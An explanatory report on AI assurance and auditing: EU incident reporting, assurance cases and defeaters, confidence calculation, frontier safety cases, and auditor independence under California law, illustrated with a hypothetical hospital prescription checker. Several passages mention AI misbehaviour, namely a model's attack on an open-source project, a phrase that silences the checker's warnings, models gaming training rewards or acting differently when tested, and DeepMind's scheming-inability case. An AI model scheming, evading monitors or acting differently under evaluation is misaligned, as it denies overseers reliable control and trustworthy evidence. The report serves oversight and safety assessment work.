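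Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 will require them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers will usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They will also have to investigate the incident, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

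The definition covers harm that has happened. An attempt like Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, which a person stopped in time, would probably not count, even if the model had been part of a high-risk system. Regulators that rely on these reports could therefore miss some of the most useful warnings.

Incidents with the prescription checker would mostly come under the EU's medical-device rules, which have similar deadlines. Those rules also require manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to report periodically on sales, how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. These figures provide at least a rough denominator for calculating incident rates.

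The hospital's software already counts orders, which gives the denominator for the miss rate, but the misses will be hard to count. If staff notice only one in five dangerous misses, a checker with 50 a year will appear to have ten. Pharmacists should therefore keep rechecking a random sample of passed orders after release.

### When to suspend a certificate

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, if a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the system's certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The Act sets no threshold for how many failures are too many. Where providers assess their own systems, there is no outside certificate to suspend, but authorities can still order them to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

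One dangerous miss should not automatically suspend the checker's certificate, because a hospital with 500,000 orders a year would expect 50 misses even if the company's claim were true. The certificate could instead be suspended after, say, 20 misses in three months. A checker exactly at the claimed rate would reach that limit in about 3% of quarters, and one with twice the rate would reach it in about 87%. But this works only if the hospital finds nearly all the misses. If staff noticed only one in five, even a checker with four times the claimed rate would almost never be suspended.

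Finding that an important assumption is false should trigger an immediate review, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Brinsa argues that an approval should cover a specific combination of model, permitted actions and safeguards. The approval should be reopened if the agent gains access to a live database, or if a supposedly contained agent turns out to be able to reach the internet, even if the model hasn't changed.

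One outdated kidney result would be enough to reopen the checker's certificate, because the same fault could affect every patient whose kidney function has recently changed. The suspension could cover only drugs whose dose depends on kidney function. Pharmacists would check those orders by hand until the company had repaired and tested the connection, and the checker could continue checking all other orders.

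## Assurance cases: combining the evidence into a claim that can be refuted

A hospital that discovers an outdated kidney result needs to know which of the prescription company's claims this undermines. An assurance case helps by setting out how the main claim depends on smaller claims, and how each of those depends on evidence. It also lets the company combine test results, logs, proofs and drills, none of which is enough alone.

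Engineers in safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for more than fifty years. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

### Two notations

The simpler notation, claims-arguments-evidence, has only the three elements in its name. An argument connects a claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it.

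Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical form, shows the same structure as a tree. Claims are "goals" in rectangles, arguments are "strategies" in parallelograms, and evidence appears as "solutions" in circles. Arrows with black heads show what supports what, while arrows with white heads point to context, such as the type of patient. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that its writer has not finished developing. Such a diagram makes weak steps easier to find.

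### A small case for the prescription checker

Suppose the company makes this top claim: "For the next year, the checker's rate of dangerous misses on this hospital's adult inpatient orders will be at most one in 10,000, and staff can stop the checker within ten minutes." A full version would also limit false alarms. The company supports the claim with five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
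| A. The checker met the limit in the test | Two recorded misses in 80,000 randomly chosen orders, with a maximum of two fixed beforehand |
| B. Next year's orders will resemble the test orders | A comparison of patients, wards and drugs in the test with the hospital's recent orders |
| C. The hospital runs the system that the company tested | Version numbers in the logs, matched with the test report |
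| D. The checker receives the same information in use as in the test | Stored tool results, compared with the laboratory's files |
| E. Staff can stop the checker in time | Timed drills, including some at night |

Each step also needs a warrant. The warrant for the first half of the top claim is statistical. A system that meets the limit on a random sample will probably meet it on other orders from the same source, provided that neither the system nor its information changes. Subclaims B, C and D state those conditions. If any of them is false, the conclusion no longer follows, however good the test was.

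### Attacking the case

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a case. It can be rebutting, a reason to think a claim is false, or undercutting, a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. GSN has an extension for drawing both kinds next to the argument they challenge.

**"The pharmacists who graded the test overlooked some of the misses."** This undercuts A, and the company can answer it with evidence. It could take 14 dangerous orders that the checker had passed and mix them in with the orders the pharmacists grade. If the pharmacists caught all 14, the company could be 95% confident that they catch more than four in five. At that rate, a test that allows two recorded misses needs about 78,700 orders, and the company ran 80,000. This answer holds only if the planted orders were as hard to spot as real misses.

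**"The laboratory connection sometimes returns an outdated kidney result."** This rebuts D, and the enoxaparin case proves that it happens. Running more test orders would not help, because the stored test records contained the right results. The company has to repair the connection, and could add a small conventional program that withholds a "pass" whenever the laboratory holds a newer result. Engineers could prove that this program follows its rule. But the hospital would then be running a system that the company had not tested, so C would fail until the company repeated the affected tests. In the meantime, the company could narrow the claim to exclude drugs whose dose depends on kidney function.

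**"Someone on the staff has found a phrase that silences the warnings."** Neither random test orders nor a search by hired attackers can show that no such phrase exists. The company should either exclude deliberate manipulation from the claim or list this defeater as unresolved. The hospital could then decide to keep checking every opioid order by hand.

The company might have missed the second defeater if it had examined only its model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified, and that engineers overlook these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. An analysis they cite found previously unrecognised hazards in the social and technical surroundings of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs.

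### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires developers to search for defeaters. It limits the argument to five kinds of building block and asks for deductive steps wherever possible, so that the subclaims together guarantee the claim above them. Any remaining doubt then concerns the evidence or a stated assumption. Developers also have to write counterclaims and counter-cases to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. For the checker, a counter-case would be the best available argument that it misses more than one order in 10,000.

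The finished case has to be indefeasible, meaning no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Nobody can prove that a case meets this standard, since an unknown fact might still defeat it. In practice, the standard requires searching for defeaters thoroughly enough for the risk, and recording every defeater and the response to it. The search is easier for familiar dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applied the approach to a scheming coding agent and to a future superintelligence, and found the coding agent's routes to harm much easier to list.

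Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. One way to express this is to compare how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true and if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

A checker with half the permitted miss rate has a 22% chance of processing 30,000 orders without a miss, while one with twice the permitted rate has a 0.25% chance. A failure-free test is about 90 times as likely with the better checker, so it is strong evidence that the checker being tested is the better one. Pharmacists might find the explanations convincing in either case, so their approval would be about equally likely with both checkers and would provide little evidence.

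*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". Their method lets people calculate a probability for the top claim, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports their warning that the probability means little as an absolute value and is useful only for comparisons.

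### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set out in 2015, treats confidence as the result of removing reasons for doubt. It builds the argument around defeaters from the beginning, whereas Assurance 2.0 starts with a positive case and then attacks it. A team lists the ways a claim, its evidence or an inference could be wrong, tries to eliminate each one, and records the result as a pair of numbers. Once the company had repaired and retested the laboratory connection, the three defeaters above would give 2|3, meaning two eliminated out of three.

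The pair keeps unresolved doubts visible, but it is a poor measure for comparing cases. A team that eliminated 99 trivial doubts out of 100 would score 99|100 even if the remaining one was fatal. Finding a new defeater also worsens the score, so a manager who wants a good score has a reason to stop looking. Reviewers therefore need to read the open defeaters as well as the score.

### Why multiplying probabilities can mislead

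People usually judge the subclaims in an assurance case separately, so the company can't simply multiply their probabilities. If it is 95% confident in each of A to E but doesn't know how they are related, it can conclude only that the chance of all five being true is between 75% and 95%. Multiplying would give 77%. That calculation was valid for the five steps of an override because each probability there assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

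The error can be more dangerous when two arguments are meant to reinforce each other. Suppose a test and a design review each justify 90% confidence in the same claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%, so the company might report 99% confidence. But if both rely on the same faulty drug guide, the second may add no confidence to the first.

The product also depends on how the author divides up the argument. Twenty subclaims at 95% each give 36%, while merging them into five at 95% each gives 77% without any new evidence. A subclaim that nobody wrote down counts as certain. If the company had forgotten D, the subclaim that failed, its total would have risen from 77% to 81%.

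Even a correct probability can make a system seem safer than it is. Suppose the company is rightly 95% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000, but the rate would be one in 100 if that claim were false. The expected rate could then be almost six in 10,000, or about 300 misses a year at the hospital instead of 50, with most of them due to the 5% chance that the claim is false.

The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. One approach, subjective logic, at least separates ignorance from evidence against a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to pass three numbers up through the argument: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, $r$ successes and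 $s$ failures give

$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\quad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\quad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Someone might assign a 50% probability both to an override that nobody has tested and to one that worked in 50 of 100 drills. Subjective logic gives the untested override an uncertainty of 1, and the tested one a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The hospital should test the first and repair the second. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating such numbers while a system is in use. The method cannot account for a subclaim that nobody thought to include.

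### What proposals for AI would require

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four grounds on which a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, or control measures may be strong enough to prevent it. If neither is true, the developer would have to show that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or rely on credible AI advisers. Inability is the easiest to refute, since one demonstration of the capability is enough, but developers lose this argument as their models improve.

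Traditional safety cases also assume that engineers specify a system before they build it and can freeze the version they have assured. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover a model's abilities after training, and that a supplier may change the model in ways its customers can't control. It offers reusable templates for problems like these, including one for tasks without an agreed right answer, where the developer must show that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. For the hospital, the claim could be that pharmacists using the checker miss no more dangerous orders than pharmacists working alone. A trial could refute this only if the hospital knows how many such orders pharmacists miss without the checker.

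Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes using software to keep the case up to date. Each test result is stored as a machine-readable record of the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the conditions and a link to the evidence. The record includes a hash of the exact model or dataset, so a result for model 4.2 cannot be mistaken for a result for model 4.3. Rules then combine the records, and an automatic gate blocks any release that lacks the required results.

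The gate is useful, but the rules for combining results need as much scrutiny as the results themselves. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule for two models that vote could give the pair the lower of their robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. But if the system is correct only when both models are, the true figure could be as low as 0.4, because the models may fail on different inputs. Zhao's prototype shows that software can enforce a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy prevents harm.

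Developers also need to record what they did about each objection. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and arranged them under six questions. A shortened card for the kidney result might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The laboratory connection returned a result that was three weeks old |
| Who? | The hospital's investigator found the fault |
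| When? | March 2027, in use, with retrieval software 1.9 |
| Where? | Subclaim D, for every drug whose dose depends on kidney function |
| Why? | The test records contained correct results, so the test could not reveal the fault |
| How? | Repair the connection, block passes based on old results, retest, and reopen the card if it happens again |

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether reviewers who use them make better decisions.

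OpenAI would require such documents before a model is finished. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists what the documents should cover:

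- **Training.** The developer has looked for and repaired tasks that reward cheating, and has tracked whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** The barriers around the model have several layers, and testers keep trying to break through them.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

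OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, by November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of a model's development. A claim to meet the monitoring requirement would be much easier to refute if the requirement specified what share of planted misbehaviour the monitors must catch.

### How well people and models judge defeaters

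A search for defeaters helps only if reviewers can recognise the important ones. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 defeaters that an earlier project had generated with a language model for two industrial assurance cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a flaw, located it in the argument and explained why it mattered.

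The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider protection |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For cruise control, the reviewers gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave most defeaters the top mark, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. The negative kappa therefore means that their marks were of little use for separating good explanations from bad ones, not that they held opposite views. With only two reviewers, the figures are a rough guide to how much experts in general would agree.

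Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the marks, and it achieved an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification accuracy. This could save time, but the software learned from the same reviewers, and the marks depend mostly on whether a defeater is specific and sounds reasonable, so a false defeater can still score well. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's concern that a generic search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis.

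Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review whole assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models may well do better. Human reviewers also struggle, because they often know much less about the system than its developers and have to find the argument in hundreds of pages. Some end up checking mainly the presentation.

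A better test would be to plant known flaws in otherwise sound cases, then count how many each reviewer finds and how many false objections each raises. This would measure the reviewers' catch rate, as the hospital needs to do for its pharmacists.

### When the developer writes the case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, had failed to deal with the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

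An AI company whose product has good test scores could easily make the same mistake. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should instead try to show it is unsafe. This is a serious objection to assurance cases, because the developer usually knows the system best and gains most from its approval.

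Independent reviewers can help test an assurance case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports how six outsiders, each working about one day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Part of this argument rested on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

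The reviewers found two counterexamples, both disasters that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike crash clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion for financial losses, but one counterexample is enough to refute the premise. Gemini may still be unable to cause severe harm, but DeepMind would need a different argument to show it.

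Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Their most concrete objection came from looking for counterexamples.

Hiring an outsider is not enough, however. QinetiQ was the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser for the Nimrod case, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for failing in that role. A challenger also needs time, access and the freedom to disagree. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI has invited outsiders to assess claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion".

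A formal record of dissent makes objections harder to ignore inside a company. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require someone to look for flaws in the safety case, independently estimate the risk, and write a dissenting report. The training team must respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. This improves on a case that contains only supporting evidence. But those leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the process if they could read the dissent and the response.

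The developer should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case thought this particularly important because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case says a model lacks. The prescription company could agree to withdraw its claim if any of the following happened:

- pharmacists recorded more than two misses in the planned 80,000 test orders
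- the hospital found 20 dangerous misses in three months of use
- the checker passed an order using an older kidney result than the laboratory held
- the company changed the model, the retrieval software or the prompt without repeating the affected tests

If the hospital put these conditions in its contract, it could suspend the checker as soon as one of them was met, without first persuading the company that the failure mattered.

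## Who checks the evidence: auditors, access and certificates

A hospital can write withdrawal conditions into its contract, but it also needs to know whether the prescription company drew its 80,000 test orders at random and whether its pharmacists recorded every miss. Few hospitals have the staff to check, so most would have to rely on an auditor, an outsider who examines the company's evidence and reports to people who can't examine it themselves.

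The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise than an internal review. It also warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want are "notoriously difficult" to construct. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a test badly or reported only the good results, but can't make up for weaknesses in the test itself.

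### Certifying a company, a product or an auditor

Buyers can easily mistake one kind of certificate for another. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certified companies' management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, launched three schemes that look at products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each one covers:

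- **Biometric systems.** BSI follows the EU AI Act's assessment procedure for high-risk biometric systems, reviewing the documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model and its data. BSI is not yet a notified body, so for now the scheme only helps a company prepare for the legal assessment.
- **Language-model applications.** BSI tests the finished application, including its prompts, retrieval system and safeguards, for qualities such as correct answers and factual consistency. The customer receives an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement.
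- **Risk management for one product.** BSI assesses how well the company identifies and controls the product's risks. Success earns a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust.

The second scheme would be most useful to the hospital because it measures what the checker does. The third is less reassuring than it sounds because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no limit on dangerous misses.

A certificate can also be about the auditor. In March the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a testing company, to assess biometric AI. California is creating a credential for AI auditors in general. Such a credential means that someone judged the auditor competent, but it isn't evidence about any system the auditor has examined. California's law requires the state to publish a statement that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system, presumably because vendors would be tempted to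 suggest otherwise.

### Who sets the criteria

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets each large developer write its own safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law trusts companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. However, an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can only find commitments it has broken, so a company can pass by making modest commitments.

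SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives auditors more say. It creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

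An earlier version of the bill defined an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the enacted law contains no such standard. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same checker and apply different limits on dangerous misses. If companies can choose between them, the IVO with the more lenient limit will probably get more work.

The experts whom Newsom convened want to remove this choice. They recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The recommendations would not produce a limit for the prescription checker, because they address only catastrophic risks, which current state law defines as single events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

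Taylor notes that a federal executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, so outsiders cannot read the criteria. *What Should Be Done*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional written that month by a former White House staffer, argues that the order's voluntary testing programme had in practice become a licensing system. In this account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, but nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. The author accepts that the security concerns are serious. Even so, developers can't gather evidence for a requirement that nobody has stated, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

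### Who pays

Under SB 813, an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying extra for a pass, but an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assembly member behind the auditor registration law, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports.

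Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping is harmful even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe checker, and their errors are independent. A company that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and it only has to show the hospital that one.

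Some evaluators charge no fees. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). It depends on donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and it still needs companies to give it access. The pressure Saurous described comes from that need as well as from money.

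Anthropic, by contrast, is for now paying for outside testing directly because it considers the work urgent. It is embedding staff from Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

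Pooling the money would solve only part of the problem if each company still chose its own auditor, because an auditor who published harsh findings might never be chosen again. The California experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. This would also prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, though the state would need officials who know which auditor suits which system. The experts also suggest a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service, but while audits are voluntary, the added cost would discourage companies from having them.

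Auditors can have conflicts of interest besides fees. AB 1405, the registration law Newsom signed with SB 813, bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or accepting an audit when any interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. According to Mondaq, it also bars them from staffing an audit with anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

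People move in the other direction too. Ziosi's report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The writer, Tino Cuéllar, later welcomed the California recommendations in his role as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that either move affected the report, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. The rule on objectivity might cover an auditor who is already negotiating with the company, but it would be hard to apply to one who only hopes for an offer.

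### What the auditor can see

An auditor who can only send orders to the prescription checker can estimate how often it misses dangerous ones. The auditor needs the company's internal records to find out whether it discarded an earlier test that went badly, and needs the training data to find out whether it included test orders. In the auditing game with a planted objective, the one team that failed could only query the model.

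In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking for much more access than this. They want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. They also want evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest and to keep full editorial control, because access does little to help the hospital if the company can delete the findings.

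SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access, so each one has to negotiate access with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, gives the best technical reason for embedding. He thinks that effort's main mistake was keeping its testers outside the companies. Chipmakers measure each wafer during production, so they can find a faulty step in time to correct it, whereas AI evaluators mostly test the finished model. An embedded evaluator could see the prescription company train on an order that belonged in the test set, while an outsider who arrived a year later might find only an excellent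 score. But evaluators who share an office with developers for months may come to think like them, so perhaps those who have worked there longest should not write the final report.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much an auditor may depend on the company's employees. In October 2026 the company dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Both said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account, according to CNBC, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

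The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company has good reasons to control who shares information about its models and security, and an auditor needs employees who can say where to look. A written agreement could meet both needs if it listed what staff may tell the auditor without asking a manager and gave them a confidential way to do so. California's experts also recommend extending legal whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

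### What the report has to contain

AB 1405 sets minimum requirements for reports on audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, a report must give the audit's scope and objectives, its results and supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limitations. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards and include a signed and dated statement of compliance. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

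The limitations may be the most informative part of the report for the hospital. For example, knowing that the auditor tested 5,000 orders from two hospitals and did not see the training data would help the hospital judge how far to rely on a favourable result. A report could meet these requirements without including a miss rate, since the auditor may not have measured one in an audit of controls.

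IVOs must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, summarising their methods and disclosing changes in their funding that bear on their independence. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require the report to include how many systems passed and failed, so an IVO that had never failed a system would not have to reveal it.

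Under SB 813, an audit that followed the state's standards is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case when someone sues over harm from an AI system. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but also to prefer undemanding ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the same organisation adds that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

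Audit reports would be easier to compare if they stated how thorough the audit was. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). The lowest covers time-limited audits of a system, and the highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. For the prescription company, a low level might mean two weeks of testing with documents that the company selected, while a high one might mean permanent access to its servers and independent records of every training run. Because the levels grade the audit rather than the product, a high-level audit can establish with great confidence that a checker is dangerous. A company should therefore not be able to advertise its level without also giving the auditor's verdict.

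### Who can refuse

Under the EU's rules, a company may not put a product on the market if a notified body refuses to certify it. Few of the new arrangements outside the EU give an auditor's findings a comparable effect.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Technical threshold | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Binds the state agency and IVOs; developers need no audit | None | An IVO can lose its designation |
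| California AB 1405 | Binds auditors; they must register by 2029 | None | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| Newsom's September order | Binds state agencies | None | Nothing for developers |
| California's November recommendations | No, unless the legislature acts | The state would set baselines | The state could revoke an auditor's licence and, in an emergency, shut down a model |
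| White House accord | No | None; companies set internal standards | No legal penalty |
| UK assurance roadmap | No | None | Nothing |
| BSI biometric pilot | No | The AI Act's requirements | No legal effect until BSI is a notified body |
| BSI language-model test | No | Measures performance | The customer decides what to do |
| BSI risk-management scheme | No | None | No certificate or mark |

Newsom's order mainly speeds up the two laws. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). BSA, which represents software companies, objected that rules for verifiers were premature because California did not generally require private companies to have audits and had not decided which uses of AI needed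 one. The point is fair, but training and vetting auditors takes time, and requiring audits before anyone was qualified to do them would invite superficial work.

The White House accord has earlier dates and weaker obligations. On 3 December 2026, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss how to carry it out. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. An outsider could check whether a company had hired an auditor, but would find it much harder to judge whether the audit was adequate, because the companies choose the auditor and set their own internal standards.

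Britain has so far treated auditing largely as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent auditors made up a fairly small part of the market. More of them would give hospitals more choice, but the size of the market doesn't measure how many faults its companies find.

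Even without a law, a buyer such as the hospital could make a satisfactory audit a condition of purchase, choose the auditor itself and require the company to grant access. A small hospital would have little bargaining power on its own, so a national health service or a group of hospitals would be better able to insist on these terms.

### An industry body, a market of verifiers or a public test

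Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. As Taylor describes it, the leading AI companies would fund the body, and it would test models that they volunteered up to 30 days before release. An industry body is attractive because these companies employ many of the people who understand the models and could revise the tests as quickly as the technology changes. Taylor objects that it would place measurement "inside the institutions being measured". A voluntary scheme would also lack FINRA's powers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

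Fathom, a policy nonprofit, favours a market of private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed by government. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence would discourage this only if the government could tell careless verifiers from careful ones. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring IVOs into federal law. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI supports the provision on IVOs.

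Taylor wants federal agencies to require public tests when they buy AI. These would come from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, alongside the government's classified ones. His model is a programme NIST has run since 1995 to validate cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data, under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests a specific version of a module against the published standard, and the government reviews the laboratory's report before it issues a certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory but can't easily get a more lenient standard by choosing a different one, because every laboratory applies the same standard. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, so vendors have a strong reason to pass.

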